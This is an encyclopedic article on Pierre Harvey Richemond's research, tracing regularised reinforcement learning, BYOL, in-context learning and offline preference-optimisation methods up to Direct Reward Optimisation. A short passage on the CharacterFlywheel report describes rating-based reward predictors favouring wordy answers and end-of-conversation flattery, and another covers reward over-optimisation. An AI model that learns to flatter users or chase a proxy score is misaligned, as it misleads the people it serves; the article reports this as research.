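# Pierre Harvey Richemond and offline regularised reinforcement learning for aligning language models

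## Research before alignment, 2017 to 2023

Pierre Harvey Richemond is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from unlabelled data. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, he is known for Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a method for training language models introduced in a May 2024 paper of which he is the first author. The usual methods at the time learned from pairs of answers with the better one labelled, whereas DRO learns from answers that people rated one at a time, for example with a thumbs-up. DRO's central formula had already appeared in a paper he co-wrote in 2017.

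Richemond's papers list him at the Data Science Institute of Imperial College London in 2017, at both Imperial and DeepMind in 2020, and at DeepMind alone in 2022 and 2023. The DRO paper lists him at Google DeepMind. By May 2025 he was at Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. There he worked on ShiQ, a later reinforcement-learning method for such models; ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists him as eighth of ten authors on the ShiQ paper. The AI Accelerator Institute's programme for an event on 21 May 2026 describes him as Cohere's Head of Multimodal AI. It also lists a doctorate from Imperial on making deep reinforcement learning more efficient, and more than three years as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His work at Cohere includes Cohere Transcribe, an open speech-recognition model for 14 languages released in March 2026 (Cohere, 2026).

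Richemond was due to give a fireside chat on the current and future state of AI at the May 2026 event. A limited search by name found neither its content nor any other talk, post or interview in which he discusses alignment. His positions on the subject are therefore those in the papers he co-wrote.

### Rewards, policies and the regularised optimum

In reinforcement learning, a policy π gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is an answer y, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is a number that measures how good the answer is. A policy trained only to raise the expected reward can settle too early on a few actions and stop trying others. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the expected reward, a method called regularisation.

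One common penalty is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a reference policy π_ref. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all answers y.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It grows large when π often gives answers that π_ref almost never gives. With a regularisation strength τ, the quantity to maximise becomes

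J(π) = expected reward under π − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

In *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017), Richemond and Brendan Maginnis, also at Imperial, used the solution of this problem to connect two families of algorithms. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to increase J. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its "soft" version replaces that maximum with a smooth average that favours high values. Eight months earlier, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel had shown in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) that the two approaches have the same expected gradients once the objective contains such a penalty. Richemond and Maginnis wanted a shorter proof that would show why.

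Their argument starts from a candidate for the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = τ log(π*/π_ref) + τ log Z. If one puts this expression for the reward into J, the terms in π_ref cancel:

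J(π) = τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π at all, and the second is never positive. J is therefore largest when π equals π*, and its largest value is

V*(x) = τ log Z(x) = τ log E[exp(r(x,y)/τ)], with the average taken over π_ref.

This V* is the optimal value function, a single number for each prompt that gives the best attainable balance of reward and penalty. It is also the smooth maximum that soft Q-learning computes, and that is why the two families arrive at the same place. (The general identity in the paper lacks the factor τ in front of the logarithm. The formula for V* a little further on has it.)

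Suppose there are two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. At τ = 1, the best policy gives the good answer with probability 0.73. Its expected reward is therefore 0.73, and subtracting the penalty of 0.11 gives a V* of 0.62. At τ = 0.1, the good answer's probability is above 0.9999 and V* is 0.93, close to the highest reward. At τ = 10, the best policy stays close to the reference and V* is 0.51, close to the average reward of one half.

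The formula was already known, and Richemond and Maginnis list its older names: the Gibbs variational principle in thermodynamics and the Donsker–Varadhan formula in the theory of rare events. They contributed the short derivation of the equivalence from it. They call the proof rigorous for the one-step case, where a single action brings a single reward, and heuristic for longer sequences of actions. For longer sequences, they include the discounted value of the next situation in each step's value, and show that repeating the calculation brings any two starting guesses closer together. The lack of a rigorous proof for these sequences matters little for DRO, since a whole answer with one rating is a one-step problem. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the reward a policy loses by not being optimal is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the optimal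 policy and the current one.

Z is easy to compute when there are only a few actions. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute. The alignment methods of 2023 and 2024 differ largely in how they avoid this sum.

Richemond was again first of two authors on the second paper of December 2017, *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck Equation* (Richemond and Maginnis, 2017), which studies how a policy reaches its optimum. The paper limits each change of policy by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. If each policy is thought of as a heap of sand spread over the possible actions, the squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average squared distance that the grains must move to turn one heap into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it takes account of how similar actions are. If one steering policy always turns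 the wheel by 10 degrees and another always by 11, the Wasserstein distance between them is small, but the KL divergence is infinite because they have no action in common.

Each update in their scheme picks the policy that best trades a higher J against the squared Wasserstein distance from the current policy. Here the penalty inside J is the entropy term, which rewards a policy for being spread out and has no other reference. As the updates get smaller and more frequent, the sequence of policies turns into a continuous flow. A theorem that Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto published in 1998 identifies this flow as the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that are pushed by a force and jostled at random:

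∂π/∂t = −∇·(π∇r) + τΔπ.

The first term on the right is drift: probability moves uphill, from each action towards nearby actions with higher reward. The second is diffusion, the equation of spreading heat, which flattens any peak. The two balance exactly when π is proportional to exp(r/τ), the earlier optimum with a uniform reference policy. For a single particle, the same process means taking small steps up the slope of the reward and adding Gaussian noise each time, and Richemond and Maginnis saw in this a reason why noisy gradients work well in practice. (They print a minus sign before the slope in the particle version, which would send particles downhill and contradicts their own equation for the flow.)

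The result holds for continuous actions, one-step returns and deterministic rewards. They also warn that computing Wasserstein distances at every step is computationally demanding and numerically unstable. The later DRO method uses the KL divergence instead.

### BYOL and the question of collapse

By 2020 Richemond was working on how networks learn representations of images. A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from a picture and that other programs can use, for example to tell what the picture shows. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method for learning these representations. Richemond is listed fifth of fourteen authors, but the first five are equal first authors in random order. Five of his thirteen co-authors (Guo, Avila Pires, Piot, Munos and Valko) also wrote two alignment papers with him in 2024.

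Most strong methods before BYOL were contrastive. They train a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images. BYOL trains only for the similar outputs. It makes two views of each image by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring. The first view goes through the online network, which consists of an encoder that produces the representation, a projector that condenses it and a predictor. The second view goes through the target network, which has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. The predictor learns to predict the target network's output. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and that output, with both scaled to length one. Swapping the two views gives a second loss of the same kind.

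Gradient descent updates only the online network. The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights. Each step initially sets them to 0.996 times their old value plus 0.004 times the online weights, and the first factor rises towards one during training. Only the online encoder remains in use after training.

The loss allows a useless solution called collapse, in which both networks give the same output for every picture, so every prediction is perfect but the representation carries no information. Contrastive methods avoid collapse by pushing the representations of different pictures apart. Grill and colleagues had started from an experiment in which they trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. They then measured how well a simple linear classifier could sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection,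 using the trained network's representation. The classifier was right 18.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% when it used the random network's representation. Because predicting a poor target had produced a better representation than the target's own, they repeated the step continuously.

Removing either of the method's two unusual parts, the predictor or the target network, caused collapse. In runs of 300 passes through the data, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 0.2% without the predictor and to 0.3% without the target network. Grill and colleagues offered a hypothesis for why the full method avoids this. The target weights do not move in the direction that lowers the loss, so training need not end at the loss's minimum. If the predictor is always close to the best possible one, throwing away information can only make the target harder to predict, and a constant output would be unstable. In support,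 they could remove the target network without collapse if they kept the predictor near its optimum by other means, although accuracy was lower, at 66.5% when they only made the predictor learn faster.

With longer training and a standard ResNet-50 network, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet in June 2020, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier self-supervised method. A larger network reached 79.6%. Both results were records at the time. In the paper's broader impact statement, Richemond and his co-authors wrote that the method could be put to good or bad uses and warned that it could reproduce biases in its training images.

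Two groups of researchers soon proposed a different explanation. BYOL used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread across the batch of images in a training step. Each image's output therefore depends slightly on the other images, and the researchers suspected that this reintroduced the comparison between different images that BYOL had left out. Removing batch normalisation did reduce accuracy to 0.1%.

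Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, separated batch normalisation's effect on the network's scaling from any hidden comparison between images in a batch. In one experiment they used batch statistics once, to set sensible starting scales, and then trained without normalisation. Accuracy was 65.7%, far from collapse. In the other they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation and weight standardisation, which never look across images, and reached 73.9%, close to the original 74.3%. A hidden comparison within the batch therefore cannot be what prevents collapse or accounts for most of the accuracy. They concluded that batch normalisation had mainly made up for badly scaled starting weights. Richemond is listed first of eleven authors, but here too five shared first authorship in random order.

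That paper removed a wrong explanation without supplying a full one. Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, tried to supply it with little more than linear algebra, and this time Richemond was plainly the first of six authors. They simplified the method in two ways: the predictor is a single matrix, and the loss skips the scaling to length one. Let Z hold the online outputs for a batch, one row per image, and Z′ the target outputs. The best predictor is then the solution of an ordinary least-squares regression,

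P* = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀZ′,

and the predictions ZP* are the orthogonal projection of the target outputs onto the space that the online outputs span. An orthogonal projection works like a shadow cast straight down: it keeps the part of an object that lies in the plane and discards the rest. What remains of the loss is the part of the target that the online network cannot yet express.

From this they argued that the predictor matrix should be close to an orthogonal projection, so that applying it twice has nearly the same effect as applying it once and its eigenvalues are near 0 or 1. Measurements during training were consistent with this. More and more eigenvalues went to 1, so the space that the predictor preserves grew, whereas a collapse would have shrunk it. In the idealised limit where the loss goes to zero, the predictor becomes the identity matrix. The argument also explains what the other parts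 do. If gradients could flow into the target outputs, the network could lower its loss by rotating its representation, which would trigger collapse. The moving average helps to keep the predictor close to orthogonal, and when they weakened it, the predictor ended training further from an orthogonal matrix.

To test the theory, Richemond and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with formulas derived from it. The best formula reached 68.8% after 100 passes through ImageNet, compared with 67.6% for a trained linear predictor, and 72.2% after 300 passes, compared with 71.5%. These gains are modest, and an earlier formula called DirectCopy also reached 68.8% at 100 passes, though only with one setting tuned very finely. The theory's quantitative prediction held, but the theory covers only the simplified method, not BYOL as people ran it.

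### Training data and in-context learning

Richemond's other notable work of these years concerns language models more directly, although its experiments use pictures of letters. In-context learning is a large model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. GPT-3 could do this, although nobody had designed it to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked whether the statistics of the training data could be the cause. Richemond is the sixth of eight authors.

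They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. They gave a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, eight labelled images and had it label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could solve the task by memorising labels in its weights. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could take the label from the sequence instead. A second character also appeared three times, to stop the model from repeating the most common label.

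Two tests showed which strategy a model had learned. In the first, the context contained four examples each of two characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random. The model could only find the right label from the context, and guessing would be right half the time. In the second, the model had to label a familiar character that did not appear in the context, so only memory could help, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

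In-context learning grew stronger with the share of bursty sequences and with the number of different characters, which rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored versions. Giving each character several possible labels also helped. So did more variation among the drawings of one character, which surprised the researchers because it makes the task harder. This variation hurt memorisation more than use of the context. Natural language has counterparts to all of these properties: a rare word tends to recur within one text, the vocabulary is huge, and words have several meanings.

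Almost every change that strengthened in-context learning weakened learning in the weights, yet large language models do both. Chan and colleagues achieved both by making a few characters common and most rare. They drew the character of rank x with probability proportional to 1/x^α, following Zipf's law. At α = 0, all characters were equally frequent and the model used only the context. At high values of α, the model memorised the common characters and lost in-context learning. Around α = 1, it memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best value may depend on the training set-up. A plain recurrent network and an LSTM, both older designs, never beat chance on the in-context test with the same data and a matching number of parameters.

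In 2022, some models were found to rely first on the context and later drift towards memory. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can be transient. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a model that can solve a task either way uses the context first and gradually switches to memorised answers. Testing a model at only one point in training can therefore mislead. The 2022 work explained which data produce in-context learning, but an explanation of which data make it last is also needed. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides part of that explanation with a small mathematical model in which the two strategies both compete and help each other develop. When the examples in the context matched the one to be labelled, the long-term shift towards relying on the weights disappeared and in-context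 learning persisted.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea of burstiness to real language tasks, where examples vary in how closely they relate to the question and are seldom simply the same or different. It adds the condition that the examples in a context must also differ from one another, or the model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. Researchers still use the original set-up. For *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), they trained models on sequences of eight labelled items with fixed labels, three examples each of two classes, and 1,623 possible outputs.

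## Early 2024: learning from pairs of answers

In early 2024 Richemond co-wrote two papers on training language models from people's choices between two answers. He is the seventh author of both, and they appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The papers build on several methods from 2023 that simplified the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

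### From a reward model to DPO

RLHF begins with preference pairs. A person sees a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one, y_w (for "win"), over the other, y_l (for "loss"). To get from choices to rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

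The probability is 0.5 with no gap, 0.73 with a gap of 1, and 0.95 with a gap of 3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one can do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the regularised optimum that Richemond and Maginnis had used in 2017, solved for the reward:

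r(x,y) = τ log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V*(x).

V*(x) is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same number for both answers in a pair, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = τρ, where ρ = log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

ρ measures how far a policy has moved towards the preferred answer compared with the reference. If the reference gives both answers a probability of 0.01, and the policy gives the preferred answer 0.02 and the other 0.005, then ρ = log 4, or about 1.39. DPO computes ρ for the policy in training, puts τρ into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward gap, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training needs only a fixed set of pairs and generates no new text. With a single rated answer per prompt, there is nothing to subtract,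 so V*(x) stays in the equation, which DRO would later have to deal with.

### One loss for three methods

DPO soon had competitors. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, offered another offline method and reported summaries competitive with those from RLHF, at lower computing cost. Azar and colleagues introduced IPO (identity preference optimisation) the same year. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the first of Richemond's two papers, showed that all three methods minimise the average of f(τρ) over the dataset and differ only in the function f. (For SLiC, this holds for a later version that compares the policy with a reference, without the original's extra supervised term.)

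They arrived at this by treating reward learning as a classification problem: given two answers, predict which one the person chose. The obvious loss counts the wrong predictions, but it is hard to minimise because it jumps from one value to another. Statisticians have long used convex functions in its place, and three of these give the existing methods, with z = τρ:

| Method | f(z) | Loss at z = 0 | Loss at z = 1 | Loss at z = 3 |
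|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Training starts at z = 0, where the policy equals the reference, and all three losses fall as z begins to rise. At z = 3, DPO still pushes z up weakly, SLiC no longer pushes it, and IPO pulls it back towards 1. The difference matters most when people always choose the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite reward gap gives a probability of 1, so DPO can keep raising ρ without limit, whatever the value of τ, while IPO's target is ρ = 1/τ.

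Tang and colleagues illustrated this with three possible answers that always rank in the same order. At a regularisation strength of 1, DPO's loss put all the probability on the best answer, while the losses of SLiC and IPO kept the policy closer to the uniform reference. They also tried three loss functions from the classification literature that nobody had used for alignment. The exponential and Savage losses behaved like DPO's, and the truncated squared loss behaved like IPO's.

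*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach IPO's fixed target exactly and still give the worse answer the higher probability, if the reference policy strongly favours that answer.

### A squared penalty instead of the KL divergence

None of these losses contains an explicit KL penalty. To find out what keeps the policy near the reference, Tang and colleagues expanded f around zero:

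average of f(τρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · τ · average of ρ + ½ f″(0) · τ² · average of ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the term in ρ rewards movement towards the preferred answers. The term in ρ² regularises by penalising movement in either direction. Their relative weight depends on f″(0)/|f′(0)|, which is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so near the reference DPO needs twice the τ for the same balance. The expansion is exact for IPO but holds only near the reference for DPO. It fails for SLiC, whose loss is linear near zero and regularises only through the kink at z = 1.

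The squared penalty is an average over the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers. Suppose the reference gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only A with B. A policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 has ρ = 0 on every pair, so its squared penalty is zero. Its KL divergence is 2.16, because it nearly always answers C, which nobody has judged. For IPO, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data miss one of three answers, a policy can even have the lowest possible loss and an unbounded KL divergence.

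If the pairs came from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, the gradients of the squared penalty and the KL divergence would point in the same direction. (The paper gives the two gradients as equal when the penalty is ½ρ², but it omits a factor of two, which τ can absorb.) Offline, minimising the squared penalty may not minimise the KL divergence. In a toy example with overlapping bell curves, the squared penalty had several minima, some far from the reference policy, so gradient descent could settle at one of those and leave the KL divergence large.

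Tang and colleagues then measured the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training a model to summarise texts, using a public dataset of human choices. With strong regularisation, the two rose and fell together, but the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 30, so a small absolute change in the penalty went with a much larger one in the divergence. With weak regularisation, the two no longer moved together.

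Another experiment compared the six losses under controlled conditions. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the whole dataset and also served as the judge, so its preferences were treated as the ground truth. For each loss, the researchers trained smaller policies at a range of regularisation strengths for 20,000 steps and tested them every 2,000 steps against a strong fixed opponent. (The appendix gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another.) As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The peak was about equally high for every loss and came at a similar KL divergence, but the regularisation strength that produced it was around 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly around 10 for the others.

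The losses again performed about equally when the comparison used the original human labels and Google's PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries. The best strengths were now between 0.1 and 1, and strength mattered more than the choice of loss.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, did find a difference. They proved a bound on how far the learned policy can be from the best policy that such methods can be expected to reach. The bound is tighter when the loss is more curved and when the dataset covers that policy's answers better. The squared loss is equally curved everywhere, but the curvature of DPO's loss falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.05 at z = 3, so large errors in z barely change the loss. In their summarisation experiment, IPO's loss beat DPO's, and leaving out the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse. They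 concede that the squared loss assumes a less realistic model of human choice than Bradley–Terry. Their result favours IPO's loss, but the near-tie in Tang and colleagues' work suggests that careful tuning can make up much of the difference.

### Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset

The rise and fall of the win rate is an example of over-optimisation, in which a model's answers get worse even as training continues to improve its score. Rafailov and colleagues had already wondered whether over-optimisation explained a slight decline in one of their DPO experiments. One possible cause of over-optimisation is that offline losses do not enforce the intended KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that even the KL penalty is too weak.

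Their main example has four possible answers. A safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 0.05, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth answer has a reward of 0 and a reference probability of 0.4. If neither rare answer appears in the data, the data doesn't show which one is good, and a reward model may guess wrong. At τ = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum for the wrong guess gives the bad rare answer a probability of 0.94. The true expected reward drops from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03. The safe answer's probability also falls, from 0.50 to 0.06. This fits the known tendency of DPO training to sometimes lower the probability of both answers in a pair, including the preferred one.

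The cause is the exponential in the formula for the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(10), or 22,000. Huang and colleagues add a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. This limits the growth to a factor of roughly 11. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels. In the four-answer example, with the same τ and the same wrong guess, the bad answer's probability is 0.26 and the expected reward is 0.36, slightly higher than the reference's.

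For χPO, the amount of data needed depends on how well the dataset covers the policy one hopes to match. For DPO, it depends on coverage of every policy that training could produce, which is a far stronger requirement. Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on summarisation with a model of one billion parameters and GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates against a common baseline, averaged over three runs:

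| Regularisation strength | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, a regularisation strength of 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is its tolerance of long training and weak regularisation, although its performance also fell after four passes at 0.05. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) takes a different approach to the same problem. Importance sampling reweights examples from one source to represent those from another, which makes it a natural way to address the mismatch between the dataset's answers and the policy's own.

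χPO's guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary preferences, which may run in circles.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Preferences are cyclic if, for example, most people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of rewards can reproduce such choices. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore treats alignment as a game between two policies. A preference model, trained on human choices, estimates the probability that one answer beats another. Each policy maximises its probability of winning minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can gain by changing alone.

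IPO looks quite different, because it learns from a fixed dataset and involves no game. It seeks a policy whose answers beat those of μ, the policy that produced the data, subject to the same KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, the second of Richemond's two papers, connected the methods by changing where IPO's data come from. In online IPO, the current policy generates both answers and a preference model labels them. The loss stays the same, but the policy now takes the place of μ, and training comes to rest when

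π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats π)/τ),

where p(y beats π) is the probability that y beats an answer drawn from π. Because π appears on both sides, it is the best response to itself, and that makes it the equilibrium of the Nash-MD game.

Calandriello and colleagues also proved that online IPO's average update points in the same direction as self-play's, the form of Nash-MD in which a policy plays against a copy of itself. Individual updates differ because IPO adjusts the probabilities of both answers in a pair, while Nash-MD adjusts only one. Under a condition on the policy and the preference model, IPO's updates are less noisy than Nash-MD's. The equivalence does not hold for online DPO. With two possible answers, online DPO's solution can match the equilibrium only if people choose each answer equally often.

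In its general form, Nash-MD draws the opponent's answers from a mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β. IPO-MD, the paper's new method, draws both of its answers from this mixture. Setting β to 0 gives online IPO. For higher β, IPO-MD and Nash-MD still settle at the same policies, but their updates along the way differ. The resulting mixture is the equilibrium of a game with regularisation strength τ/(1−β), so β = 0.125 corresponds to a penalty about 14% stronger. Exact sampling from the mixture is infeasible for whole texts, so the researchers approximated it by mixing the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

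The researchers tested online versions of all the methods on news summaries. The policies had 770 million parameters and started from a model already fine-tuned on example summaries. The preference and reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 92,820 examples. After tuning, they trained each method three times and had PaLM 2 compare every pair of resulting models on 2,000 prompts.

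Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, 60.8% against online SLiC, 62.1% against Nash-MD and 79.1% against RLHF. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, which is within the noise, and IPO-MD's win rates against the other methods were within 1.4 percentage points of online IPO's. IPO-MD's mixture therefore brought no measurable gain over online IPO. The margin over RLHF is less certain, because the researchers chose the RLHF model after comparing six strengths at 10,000 steps, while the other methods could use their best point in up to 30,000 steps. Calandriello and colleagues note that the results cover one task and one model size.

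The online versions of DPO and IPO also did much better than the offline ones. The researchers caution that their set-up strongly favoured online training, since the starting model could already write good summaries for the preference model to compare. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, suggests that fresh answers only partly explain the advantage. In controlled experiments on DPO, a key reason repeated rounds of training did better was that they introduce a separate preference model. Zhang's method keeps the data fixed, trains a preference model on them and uses its estimated probabilities in place of the yes-or-no labels.

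## May 2024: learning from answers rated one at a time

DPO, IPO and similar methods need two answers to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on such pairs and introduces DRO, which learns from answers rated one at a time. The paper has 18 authors, of whom Richemond, Yunhao Tang, Rémi Munos and Bilal Piot contributed equally. The others include Rafael Rafailov, first author on the DPO paper, and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, first author on the IPO paper.

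### The case against preference pairs

Pairs are expensive because paid raters usually compare the answers, whereas users can give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most feedback in user logs therefore consists of one prompt, one answer and one rating, known as single-trajectory data. Comparisons also get harder as models improve, since choosing between two strong answers takes more effort. Richemond and colleagues warn that collecting preferences could in time become "a self-defeating endeavour". They expect single ratings to offer potentially orders of magnitude more data, but give no figures for volume or cost. They cite self-supervised learning, including BYOL, as a precedent where needing less supervision led to large advances.

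*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) adds that a comparison discards information about how good each answer is. Even if both answers are better than what the model usually writes, training on the pair can make one of them less likely, whereas training on separate ratings can make both more likely.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, describes several problems with single ratings. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up largely agreed with a preference-based reward model about which versions of the system were better. But users often skipped the rating after a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the predictors favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The share of positive ratings differed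 between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictors could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the quality of the answer. They also relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. The developers decided against training directly on these signals with online reinforcement learning and kept them as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

### The DRO loss

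Like DPO, DRO starts from the regularised optimum in the 2017 soft Q-learning paper, here rearranged as

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The left side is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the value of the prompt. The right side measures how far the best policy raises or lowers the answer's probability. With no second answer to cancel V*, DRO treats it as a second unknown and trains a value function V alongside the policy π. The mismatch between the two sides is

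δ(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

and the DRO loss is half its average square:

L(π,V) = ½ · average of δ(x,y)² over the prompts and answers in the data.

The answers can come from any source, which the paper represents as an unknown policy μ. Training needs no reward model and generates no new text.

In the earlier two-answer example at τ = 1, the rewards are 1 and 0, V* is 0.620, and the optimal probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. We assume that the data, like the reference policy, contain each answer half the time. For the good answer, r − V* and log(0.731/0.5) both equal 0.380. For the bad answer, r − V* and log(0.269/0.5) both equal −0.620. The loss is therefore zero, because the gap is zero for both answers.

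Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. The pair (π*, V*) always minimises the loss, and it is the only minimum if, for every prompt, μ can produce exactly the answers that π_ref can produce. The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero at (π*, V*), which is therefore a minimum. If another pair has zero loss, every gap is zero, so its policy must follow the formula for the regularised optimum, with exp(V(x)/τ) in place of Z(x). The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which happens only if V is V*, and the policy is then π*. DRO finds the partition function without computing the sum over all texts, because a language model's probabilities add up to one by construction.

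The theorem treats the reward as a fixed number for each answer. When users rate the same answer differently, the loss cannot reach zero, but minimising a squared loss fits their average rating.

The condition on μ is more demanding. If the data in the example contained only the good answer, a probability of 0.5 with V = 1 would give zero loss, and so would a probability of 0.731 with V = 0.620, so the data would not determine which is right. Any finite dataset with one answer per prompt has this problem. The loss would be zero if V equalled each answer's rating and the policy stayed at the reference, having learned nothing. DRO therefore depends on a value function that generalises across prompts. If V gives similar values to similar prompts, it cannot match every individual rating, and the policy learns from the differences that remain.

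### What the value function does

A single rating means little without something to compare it with, and V(x) provides that comparison. A thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer was good when the request is easy and users approve almost any answer, but strong evidence when most answers to the request fail.

Estimating V* directly from its formula is hopeless for many reward distributions. It requires the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's answers, and at small τ a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard bell curve and τ = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. DRO avoids the exponential. For any given policy, the value function that minimises the loss is a plain average over the data's answers:

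V^π(x) = average of r(x,y) − τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from μ.

At the optimum, every term in this average equals V*.

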